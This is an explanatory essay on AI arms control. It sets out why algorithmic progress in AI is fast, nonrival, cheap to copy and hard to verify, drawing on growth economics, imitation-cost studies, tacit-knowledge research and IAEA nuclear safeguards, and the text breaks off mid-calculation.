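# Why progress in AI algorithms is easy to copy and hard to detect

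## What software progress in AI is and what it would mean to verify it

Software progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the amount of computing developers need to bring a model to a given level of capability. It comes from better algorithms and training data, not from faster or more numerous chips. This matters for AI arms control because proposals to limit AI development usually start with chips, which are expensive objects that inspectors can find and count. An improved method is knowledge, so any number of developers can use it at the same time, and someone who understands it can take it elsewhere in their head. A government that signed a limit on AI would want to know whether its rivals were still making such improvements, but it is much less clear what inspectors would look for than it is with chips.

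The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists compute, algorithms and data as the three inputs developers work with. Compute is the computing work done in training, testing or running AI. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic. Data is the text, images and other material a model learns from, some of it now written by other models. Algorithms are the procedures that turn compute and data into a working model.

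An algorithmic idea is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better, or cheaper to train or run. One example is a better optimizer, the rule by which training adjusts a model's parameters, which are the millions or billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour. A better optimizer reaches the same performance in fewer steps. Another example is a data filter. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019, learned mostly from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes how, by 2025, the builders of public data collections were scraping the whole internet and training a small classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. Some ideas are little more than a number. In 2022 researchers found that developers could get better models from the same compute by changing the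 ratio of data to parameters.

A training recipe is the full set of such choices for one model: its architecture (the layout of its calculations), optimizer, data mix, schedule and code. Some developers publish their recipes. Patel and Han could train models with methods from 2019 and 2025 side by side because developers had published at least one recipe in every year between.

An improvement is usually measured by its compute-efficiency gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same result. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. Based on how performance rose with compute under its 2025 methods, the company works out that those methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the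 new model. The gain is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.3. Multiplying the actual compute by the gain gives the effective compute, here 10^26 FLOP. The company's effective compute therefore grew tenfold in a year, while its actual compute tripled.

The measured gain depends on the size of the run the company uses for the comparison. In Davidson's example, the gain would have been 2.5 if the company had tried its 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, because many improvements save proportionally more compute in larger runs.

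### How fast the requirement falls

Software progress in AI is probably very fast, though nobody can say how fast with much confidence. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, reviews the published estimates. Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. The estimates reviewed range from about 1.1 to 300 times. Policy papers often cite a lower figure, 3 times a year, from work that Ho and colleagues published in 2024 on models released between 2012 and 2023. That figure covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

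Researchers estimate such rates in two ways. In the first, they choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and plot those models' compute against their release dates. The slope of a line fitted to these points gives the rate. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher fitted a line for each of a dozen scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. The median rate was 16 times a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60 times a year.

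The individual lines are less reassuring. One, based on seven months of data, had a slope of about 30,000 times a year. Another, with a slope of 2, was based on two models released five weeks apart. In a more extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Annualized, that is a rate of 5 to the twelfth power, or more than 200 million times. A commenter on Scher's post objected that a few models whose makers had wasted compute were driving the result. When Scher reran the analysis without the two named models, the median stayed the same and the average fell to 44. The commenter withdrew the objection but still thought the method was unreliable. Scher's overall estimate for the following year was 20 times, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

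The other way is to fit an equation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues put many benchmarks on one scale of capability and in effect treated a model's score as

capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where b stands for the quality of the software. They found k to be about 0.168 and b to be rising by about 0.297 a year. A year of better software was therefore worth 0.297 / 0.168 ≈ 1.77 on the logarithmic scale of compute, and e^1.77 is about 6. That is their central estimate, 6 times a year, but across three families of models the answer ranged from 1 (no progress at all) to 50.

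Both methods have little data to work with. Each model needs a compute figure, a capability score and a release date, but developers often don't disclose the compute, and benchmarks become too easy to track a trend for long. There is little public data on compute for post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions, so gains there mostly go unmeasured. Developers can also tune a model to the tests. The equations rely on assumptions too. In one paper, Ho assumed that every laboratory has equally good software at any given date, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that without that assumption the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower, which Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

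Steven Byrnes is more sceptical still. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes estimates that all improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer architecture itself, total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year, and credits much of the rest to better data and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). This is partly a dispute about what counts as an algorithm. If developers now need less compute to reach the same performance, a limit on compute is weaker whatever the reason, but the reason matters to anyone deciding which research to prohibit.

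Scher distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the contribution of better methods to capabilities that no model has yet. Catch-up may well be faster, because developers already know the capability is possible and can use the stronger model to train smaller ones. Catch-up is also the first kind of progress that a cap on training compute has to withstand.

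The published rates may also be out of date. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's published figures on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. More compute also lowers loss, so these figures alone don't give a rate of software progress. More relevant evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute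 did not explain the change. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks.

### What this does to a cap on compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), is a full draft of the kind of treaty that these rates could undermine. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must report it beforehand, submit the code, open the data to inspection and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10^22 FLOP get no oversight. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese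 model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues describe their thresholds as guesses that need further study.

Article V lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside declared facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At their rated speed 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would get through 10^22 FLOP in a week and 10^24 in two years. (Real training might manage half the rated speed, which doubles both times.)

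The two thresholds differ by a factor of 100. Once software progress has cut the compute needed for a given capability a hundredfold, a developer could use 16 unmonitored chips for a week or two to reach a capability that required a run at the ban threshold when the treaty came into force. If the compute requirement falls by a factor of g each year, this takes ln 100 / ln g years.

| Fall in required compute per year | Whose figure | Years to a hundredfold fall |
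|---|---|---|
| 2 times | low end of Ho's interval | 6.6 |
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues, in the treaty paper | 4.2 |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess | 2.0 |
| 50 times | high end of Ho's interval | 1.2 |

The sum assumes equal gains at every scale, which is doubtful. In experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found much smaller gains in small training runs than the headline rates imply for large ones. The sum also assumes that research carries on as before. Under a treaty that banned large runs, developers could no longer test some ideas, and smaller models would have no new, stronger models to learn from. Erosion would therefore probably be slower than the table suggests, but it would probably continue, because developers could still copy from the strong models that already exist, many of which are free to download.

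The draft allows the coalition to keep lowering the limits, but the size of cluster that inspectors must watch then shrinks as fast as the compute requirement. If the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, a limit of 16 H100s becomes a limit of fewer than two after two years. If it falls by a factor of 10, that takes one year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier work by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, gives a similar example for a large project, in which a training job that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needs only about 1,000 in 2024. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that no tolerable monitoring system would survive more than a few years of this progress. They worry even more about sudden jumps, which give less warning than a steady trend. By the estimate they cite, the Transformer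 cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress in one step.

An alternative is to limit what a model can do instead of its compute. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer this, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that this loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in its second stage of training, including much of its skill at science and programming. A loss limit also depends on developers being willing to have their models measured, so it would not help much against a covert project (prohibited work that nobody has declared to inspectors).

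The remaining option is to restrict the research itself, which Scher and colleagues propose with evident reluctance. Their definition of the methods they would restrict covers nearly everything in a training recipe, including architectures, optimizers, data curation and generation, and training algorithms.

### What there would be to verify

Verification means using inspection, measurement, interviews or espionage to find out whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. It is easiest when the forbidden activity has a physical signature, such as a material, an emission, a facility or a use of energy that outsiders can detect. A frontier training run has one because it takes thousands of specialised chips, which need a building and a great deal of electricity. An algorithmic idea has no physical signature, but it may leave indirect traces in people, records, spending, experiments or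 products. The treaty draft relies on such traces. If inspectors find an unfamiliar technique in the code of a run they are monitoring, they are to treat it as evidence that someone has done restricted research.

Whether an idea can be copied, whether outsiders can detect its discovery, and whether they can detect its use are separate questions. For example, anyone who hears the corrected ratio of data to parameters can copy it, because it is only a ratio. According to Byrnes, exposing the old mistake took a number of very large training runs, which have a physical signature, but a satellite picture of the data centre would not have shown what the researchers were testing. Using the ratio changes nothing about the building. An inspector who can read the training code and see how much data goes in will spot it at once, but will probably never know without that access. The draft treaty gives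 inspectors this access only for runs above 10^22 FLOP.

A laboratory that guards an idea well makes it harder both to copy and to detect. METR's visit to Anthropic was friendly, but the team still could not publish most of the evidence it had found most informative, because Anthropic had redacted it to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Inspectors from a rival state would ask to see the same material.

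## The economics of ideas and the cost of copying them

If a competitor had learned the methods in the evidence that Anthropic redacted, Anthropic could still have used all of them. Economists call such knowledge nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use it at once without leaving less for anyone else. Paul Romer built a theory of economic growth on this property and won a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for it. The same property explains why a government can take chips away from a rival but can't take away an idea. A rival may still have to spend money to copy an idea, and economists have found that the cost varies a great deal.

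### Ideas and objects

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) classifies goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents anyone else's, and excludable if its owner can stop other people from using it. Rivalry depends only on the nature of the good, while excludability also depends on the law. An AI chip is both rival and excludable, since a chip that is busy with one company's training run can't work on another's, and its owner can physically keep others from using it. Romer gives computer code as an example of a good that an owner can make excludable, by encrypting it or suing people who copy it. Code is still nonrival, because a second user takes nothing from the first.

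Romer contrasts a design with the ability to add. A person who knows how to add can't be in two places at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. A design isn't tied to a person, so once engineers have produced it, any number of factories can use it at once. Romer admits that a design is always stored on some piece of paper or computer disk, which makes nonrivalry an idealisation. His argument holds as long as copying a design costs very little compared with creating it.

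In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2004) quotes an 1813 letter in which Thomas Jefferson compared passing on an idea to lighting a candle: "he who lights his taper at mine, receives light without darkening me". In *Paul Romer*, a later review of Romer's work, Jones (2019) divides everything in the economy into ideas and objects. Objects include oil, land, machines and an hour of a doctor's time. An idea is a set of instructions for using objects to get more out of them. An algorithmic idea fits this definition unusually well because it is literally a set of instructions.

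Romer's central argument is that a firm can double its output without repeating its design work. In his 1990 example, a firm's engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte hard disk. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, the firm then makes 100,000 disks a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but no more design hours, because both factories can use the same drawings.

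Now suppose the engineers had worked for 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte disk that the same factory could make. Two factories would produce 200,000 of these disks, or 6 million megabytes of storage. The firm would have tripled its output by doubling its design hours, factories and workers.

In symbols, let Y be output, X the full list of rival inputs (factories, workers, materials) and A the stock of ideas. F is the rule that turns inputs into output, so

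Y = F(A, X).

Multiply the rival inputs by some number λ greater than 1. An identical factory with identical workers makes as much as the first one did, so output grows in proportion:

F(A, λX) = λY.

A is the same as before because the new factory uses the old design. The nonrivalry of ideas enters the argument at this step. If the firm multiplies its stock of ideas by λ as well, and the extra knowledge is of any use, output rises by more than λ:

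F(λA, λX) > λY.

Economists call this increasing returns to scale. In a perfectly competitive market, a firm pays for each unit of an input what one more unit would add to output. Given the second equation, those payments to workers, machines and materials add up to exactly Y, so nothing is left to pay for the design. A firm will therefore do research for profit only if it can charge more than a competitive price, which usually means keeping competitors from using the result for a while. AI developers have this reason for secrecy whether or not they are breaking an agreement, so an inspector learns very little from finding that a laboratory guards its recipes closely.

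### Ten developers and one idea

In AI, a developer's effective compute, F, is its compute, X, multiplied by the compute-efficiency gain of its methods, A. If ten developers each have one unit of compute and use identical methods, with A equal to 1, their total effective compute is 10.

Suppose one of ten developers, each starting at 1, finds an idea with a threefold gain. While it keeps the idea to itself, the total is 3 + 9 = 12. Each other developer that starts using the idea adds 2, so the total reaches 30 when all ten use it. Losing its lead may matter a great deal to the first developer, but it can still train any model it could have trained before.

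Unlike copying an idea, transferring chips doesn't increase the total that developers have. Suppose ten developers each have one unit of chips. If one gives its unit to another, the first has none, the second has two, and the total is still ten. Transfers may still matter, because a developer with all ten units can attempt a larger training run than any of the ten could alone.

An algorithmic idea multiplies the compute a developer already has, so it yields nothing without chips. A limit on compute can therefore work, but it weakens as ideas spread. Suppose a treaty removes two thirds of the chips held by each of ten developers, so that their total compute falls from 10 to about 3.3. If an idea that triples effective compute then reaches all ten, their total effective compute returns to 10, even though inspectors counting chips would find every developer in compliance.

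For simplicity, the example assumes that the improvement helps developers of every size equally and that the other nine learn the idea for free. A small developer would gain less than a factor of three from an improvement that works better at larger scale, so the spread of an idea might help large developers most.

### Keeping others out

A patent or secrecy can limit who uses an idea, but the idea is still nonrival, meaning that one person's use doesn't prevent another's. Romer illustrates this with the alleged thefts of Du Pont's secret process for making Lycra, Intel's chip designs and General Electric's drawings for turbine blades. All three companies could still use the information at issue. The theft of a method is also harder to detect than the theft of a chip, and the owner may never discover it because no files are missing.

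In *Paul Romer*, Jones adds that societies can also forget ideas, as they did with Roman concrete, and then have to reinvent them. That doesn't make the ideas rival either. Exclusive control of an idea is more fragile than ownership of an object, because it has to hold against everyone who knows the idea, for as long as they know it.

While at the RAND Corporation, Kenneth Arrow worked out many of the reasons that markets handle information badly as a commodity, which he set out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Information often costs very little to transmit, and without special legal protection, anyone who buys it can reproduce it at almost no cost and compete with the seller. Buyers also can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. People who use information reveal part of it, and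 employees take it with them when they change jobs.

Arrow thought the law could only partly protect an owner of information, because it is hard to say where one piece of information ends and another begins. If tests show that a certain metal resists high heat, anyone who then uses the metal for its heat resistance is using the result. So is an inventor who hears about the result and decides to test chemically related metals. Arrow thought patent laws would have to be "unimaginably complex and subtle" to make all such users pay.

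Arrow worried that companies would do too little research, but the same difficulties would affect a treaty to restrict it. Negotiators would have to define what counts as using a prohibited idea, and the definition could give the idea away, since a researcher who hears only that a rival has managed without some expensive training step already knows where to look. A very broad definition, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, avoids part of this problem by covering nearly everything. Inspectors would face the same problem as buyers of ideas, because to confirm that a secret method is harmless, they would generally have to learn what it is, and their government may then have it too.

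Arrow's remark that use reveals information holds better for products than for the processes that make them. In *R&D and Innovation*, the University of Pennsylvania economist Edwin Mansfield (1984) reports that firms worried more about sending process technology abroad than product technology, and thought it much harder to tell whether a foreign firm was illegally imitating a process. In 1974, seven large chemical companies expected to exploit 72% of their projects for entirely new products abroad through foreign subsidiaries, but only 17% of their projects for entirely new processes. For the other 83% of process projects, they planned to export the goods and keep the process at home.

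A training recipe is a process in this sense, and the trained model is its product. Companies sell access to the model and keep the recipe secret, much as the chemical firms did. Customers can test the model for months without finding out which optimizer its developer used. Mansfield's *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change* repeats an argument from 1967 that firms can often keep new processes secret and have trouble learning what processes their rivals use.

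Secrets don't seem to last long. In a survey of 100 American firms published in 1985, Mansfield found that rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about a new product or process, including how it worked, within about a year. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* reports longer lags, measured by how long one firm's work took to appear in another's citations. The most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. The two measures differ less than they seem to, because engineers can know about a method for years before they build on it and publish something that cites it.

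Some of the leakage is voluntary. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at eleven American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap. Ten of the eleven firms routinely traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would call an acquaintance at another mill, who would help if the information seemed useful but not vital, and would expect the same in return. One firm earned an extra $140 a ton because it alone could roll a certain shape. It kept the technique secret for several years, until its production staff explained it to a competitor at a trade meeting. Similar habits among AI researchers help explain how methods leak between their companies.

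### What a copier has to carry

In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones describes ideas as instructions that someone could write as a string of ones and zeros. This suggests that we could crudely compare things an AI developer might want to copy by the length of their strings.

| What the copier takes | Approximate size | How it can travel | What the copier still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence giving the best ratio of data to parameters | 100 bytes | In someone's memory | Code, data and the chips for a full training run |
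| A training script of 600 lines | 30 kilobytes | As an email or a dozen printed pages | Data and the chips for a full training run |
| A trained model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each | 1 terabyte | On a portable drive, or in a little over two hours on a gigabit connection | Enough chips to run the model |
| A rack of 72 Nvidia chips | 1.4 tonnes | By truck | A building, cooling and about 120 kilowatts of power |

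A short script like the one in the table can train a small language model. A leading company's code is far longer and spread over many programs that depend on each other. But even a million lines of 50 characters each would take up only 50 megabytes, which fits on the cheapest memory stick.

The sentence, the script and the trained model are all nonrival, so the owner still has them after someone copies them. The rack is a physical object, and someone who takes it leaves the owner without it. Copying the trained model gives the copier the benefit of all the compute that went into it. Someone who copies only a recipe, such as the sentence or the script, has to repeat the training, though a better recipe reduces the compute needed. A copier with few chips would therefore much rather have the model.

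The model is also easier to guard than an algorithm. A security team can set an alarm for a terabyte leaving its network, but it is unlikely to spot 30 kilobytes in a day's email, and it cannot detect a sentence that an employee remembers. This advantage doesn't apply to open-weight models, because their developers have already put the files on the internet.

### What imitation costs

Imitating a competitor's product costs companies more than these sizes suggest. In 1981, Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first attempt to measure that cost. They collected data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them, and for the other 14 the innovating firms supplied detailed estimates of what imitation would cost.

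Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports that imitators spent, on average, about 65% of what the innovator had spent and took about 70% as long. But for about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original, and for about one in seven, it cost at least as much as the original. In many of those last cases, long experience with related products had given the innovator know-how that competitors couldn't get from a patent or any other document.

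The firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by only 11%, though by about 30% for prescription drugs. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper and quicker, because the innovator would have had to disclose what it was keeping secret.

Suppose the ratio were 65% in the example of the ten developers. If the first developer used a full year's compute, one unit, to find the threefold idea, each of the others would need 0.65 units to copy it. In the year it copied the idea, a developer would have 0.35 units left for training, which the idea would make worth 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 units, barely more than the 1 unit it would have had without copying. From the second year on, it would have 3 units of effective compute a year. The developers' total effective compute would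 therefore still rise from 10 to 30, but later than if copying took little compute.

The 65% figure probably does not hold for AI. Mansfield's sample is small and more than forty years old, and its imitation costs cover more than learning an idea. They include pilot plants, factory equipment, and starting up production and marketing. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) described the wider evidence on how well inventors could keep the benefits of their work as "scattered and unsystematic". For a developer that already has chips and trained researchers, adopting a simple algorithmic idea probably costs much less than 65% of what it cost to find. For a complete training recipe, whose choices depend on one another, the fraction could well be as high as in Mansfield's sample.

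The trained researchers needed for copying account for a large part of its cost. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 and 1990 that a firm needs related knowledge of its own to recognise, understand and use a good idea from outside. They called this ability absorptive capacity. On their account, firms do research partly to make discoveries and partly to stay able to use other people's. Mansfield had similarly described research as a "window" on what others are doing. Countries that spent heavily on research in an industry tended to make new products in it quickly, even when the invention came from elsewhere.

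Absorptive capacity, the expertise needed to use an outside idea, limits who is likely to copy one. A published improvement to an optimizer is of little use to a government with no one who has trained a large model, but the dozen or so organisations that train them all the time can use it immediately. Those are the organisations a treaty's drafters would most want to restrain. Research allowed under an agreement would also maintain absorptive capacity, because scientists who kept training small models for medicine or weather forecasting would still be able to use a prohibited method when they heard of one.

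### Skills that nobody has written down

The argument that ideas are expensive to copy is strongest for tacit knowledge, which is skill gained by practice that its holder cannot fully write down. Nuclear weapons are the best-known example. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on the history of these weapons and the recollections of their designers to suggest that such skill is crucial to developing them. The physics has been public for decades, but much of what designers know is judgement they acquired by working alongside older designers.

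In a summary for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that the physicists of the Manhattan Project expected the hard part of building a bomb to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Turning the material into a bomb seemed so straightforward that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to bother joining the new laboratory at Los Alamos. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

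MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design work stopped and the last designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would be, in a qualified sense, uninvented. A country that wanted them again would have to redo much of the original work. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse. Supporters of an AI treaty might similarly hope that prohibited skills would fade as researchers moved on to other work.

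It is debatable how far the argument holds even for bombs. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, young physicists with no weapons experience produced a credible bomb design from published sources, which suggests that tacit skill matters more for building a bomb than for designing one. Supporters of MacKenzie and Spinardi can reply that having a design is still far from having a weapon.

Romer's theory can accommodate all of these costs without changing its equations. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones considers a factory that needs extra copies of a blueprint, which cost money to make. The copies are objects, so they belong in X with the other rival inputs, while the design belongs in A. Jones then supposes that a team of scientists has to learn the design before the factory can use it. The scientists also belong in X, since they can't work on two projects at once. To double output, the firm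 now needs twice as many scientists and factories, but it still needs only one design.

The inputs to a weapons programme can be sorted the same way. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what a country needs to build a nuclear weapon: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money and a test site. Nearly all of these are rival. The bomb differs from an AI method in that so many of its rival inputs are unusual.

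The costs included in X can still be large, and a shortage of skilled engineers can delay the spread of an idea for years. That delay would benefit an agreement, but it does little to help inspectors see what is going on. The copier does the work on its own premises, with staff and chips it may already have, and the idea's owner loses nothing that anyone would notice was missing. An outside observer could not tell whether a laboratory's twenty engineers were working on a rival's optimizer or on something else.

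### How much of the skill is in the code

Software needs less tacit skill than bomb-making because computers follow written instructions exactly. A drawing shows a machinist what shape to cut, but the machinist still needs to know how to cut it. A computer can run a training script without that kind of skill from the user. Its developers may have spent months finding a good value for the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the parameters), but the result is a number in the file, which other people can use without knowing why it was chosen. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can store, copy and pass on by impersonal means, such as computer files.

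Code also outlasts the people who wrote it, which makes it harder to rely on prohibited skills fading away. Old programs can stop working because they depend on particular versions of other programs and on hardware that manufacturers stop making. But a competent programmer can usually fix them, which is much easier than reconstructing a retired weapons designer's know-how.

A training script leaves out how its authors would adapt it to different conditions. Someone who copies it but has a larger cluster, different chips or worse data may find that its settings no longer work well, and the script seldom explains how they were chosen. Large runs also go wrong in ways that no script covers. When Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model it released in 2022, hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months and to replace more than 100 machines.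 At other times the training became unstable, and the team had to decide whether to change a setting, go back to an earlier save or wait. People who had dealt with this before would have decided faster. Meta published the team's logbook along with the model, so anyone can now read about some of this experience, but most companies keep their logs private.

An entire frontier training recipe is much harder to copy than a single idea because it depends more on tacit skill. A new optimizer may be thirty lines of code that a competent researcher can add to a working system in an afternoon and test at small scale. Running a training job on 50,000 chips takes a team that has done something like it before. If a treaty stopped large runs for ten years, teams might lose some of their skill at running them, but the optimizer code would still be as usable as before.

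AI may weaken even this protection. Romer classed the ability to add as rival because it was tied to a human body, and training the next person cost as much as training the first. An AI agent's ability to read a paper and write working code from it is stored in the model's parameters. Training the first such model is very expensive, but making another only requires copying a file, and the number of copies at work depends only on how many chips are available to run them. This kind of skilled labour moves from the human part of X into A and the chips. Researchers have begun to test how well agents can reproduce published methods without help. The better agents get at this, the less a government will need its own engineers to use an idea it has read about or stolen.

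## What inspectors measure: nuclear material, chips and algorithms compared

People who design verification for AI agreements often start from nuclear inspection, which governments have practiced for more than sixty years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. These checks, known as safeguards, depend on physical properties of uranium and plutonium. AI chips share some of these properties, but algorithmic ideas share almost none.

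### How nuclear safeguards work

Inspection begins when a country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement tells the IAEA what nuclear material it has and which facilities handle it. The country also describes each facility's layout and how material moves through it, so inspectors know where to measure. For a new plant, they get this information before any nuclear material arrives.

The amounts of nuclear material that matter to inspectors are small. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium (in which at least 20% of the atoms are uranium-235) to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. Both figures allow for losses in manufacturing.

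The glossary also estimates how long a country with everything else ready would need to turn its material into bomb parts. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel 1 to 3 months, and low-enriched uranium 3 to 12 months. Inspectors use these estimates to decide how quickly they need to detect missing material.

The main method is material accountancy, which is bookkeeping backed by measurement. It relies on the conservation of matter. Plutonium that enters a plant has to leave it or still be there, apart from a little that decays at a known rate. For each accounting period, the IAEA calculates

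MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE,

where PB is the opening stock, X is receipts and other increases, Y is shipments and other decreases, and PE is the closing stock as measured. The part in brackets is what the plant should have according to its books. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for", the gap between the books and the measurement.

If a site handles only sealed items, such as finished fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other figure means that someone has made a mistake or taken something. But in plants that process material in bulk, as a solution or powder, some of it sticks to the pipes, and every weighing and chemical analysis has some error, so MUF is never exactly zero.

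As an illustration, take a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, with a throughput of 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. (Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho for about that much.) Suppose the plant begins the year with 500 kg, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and measures 560 kg at the end. Then

MUF = (500 + 8,000 − 7,900) − 560 = 40 kg.

The records show 40 kg missing, or five significant quantities. But if the measurements have an overall error of 1% of the year's throughput, the uncertainty is 80 kg, and a 40 kg gap could easily appear even if nobody had taken anything. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation, and inspectors want a 95% chance of catching a theft with no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, they can achieve this only for thefts of about 263 kg or more, enough for more than thirty bombs.

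Drawing up the balance more often helps. The plant handles about 667 kg in one month, and 1% of that is less than 7 kg, so the sudden loss of 8 kg would at least look suspicious. But a country could instead take a few hundred grams at a time and hide the loss in the measurement error. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF.

Inspectors therefore supplement accountancy with seals on containers and cameras in storage rooms, so that they don't have to measure everything again on each visit. One type of seal runs a fibre-optic loop through the lid and records every time someone opens it. Seals work because plutonium can't leave a closed container without passing through an opening. A broken seal may be an accident rather than theft, and inspectors can find out which by measuring what is inside.

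Inspectors can often measure nuclear material without opening its container. Plutonium gives off heat and radiation whether or not anyone is using it, and inspectors can use a calorimeter to estimate the amount of plutonium from its heat. Another instrument, which surrounds a spent fuel assembly, can show that a single fuel pin is missing.

Environmental sampling relies on differences between isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, so a particle with 60% must have come from enriched material. Processing plants shed such particles on walls and equipment. Inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths, and laboratories analyse individual particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. The particles can reveal work that stopped before the inspectors came. The method is so sensitive that inspectors first swipe their own hands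 and clothing, in case they brought the particles with them.

The hardest task is to find material that a country never declared. Making bomb material takes an enrichment or reprocessing plant with specialised equipment, which limits what inspectors have to look for. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the 1997 Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including the right to take swipe samples at places they choose. If a country has accepted both the protocol and the agreement it supplements, the IAEA may eventually conclude that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The IAEA bases this conclusion on finding no sign of undeclared work, which does not prove that there is none. These methods also do not detect the design of a bomb on a computer, which the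 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to ban.

Nuclear verification is therefore imperfect, and governments have had to decide how much doubt they can accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how many suspicious tremors a government could leave unexplained, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that would have needed such inspections.

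### The same calculation for an idea

Suppose inspectors tried to keep accounts for an algorithmic idea, say a better optimizer. Laboratory A knows it at the start of the year and laboratory B does not. In June, A licenses the idea to B, and both report the transfer honestly. A has an opening stock of one idea, no receipts, one shipment and a closing stock of one, so

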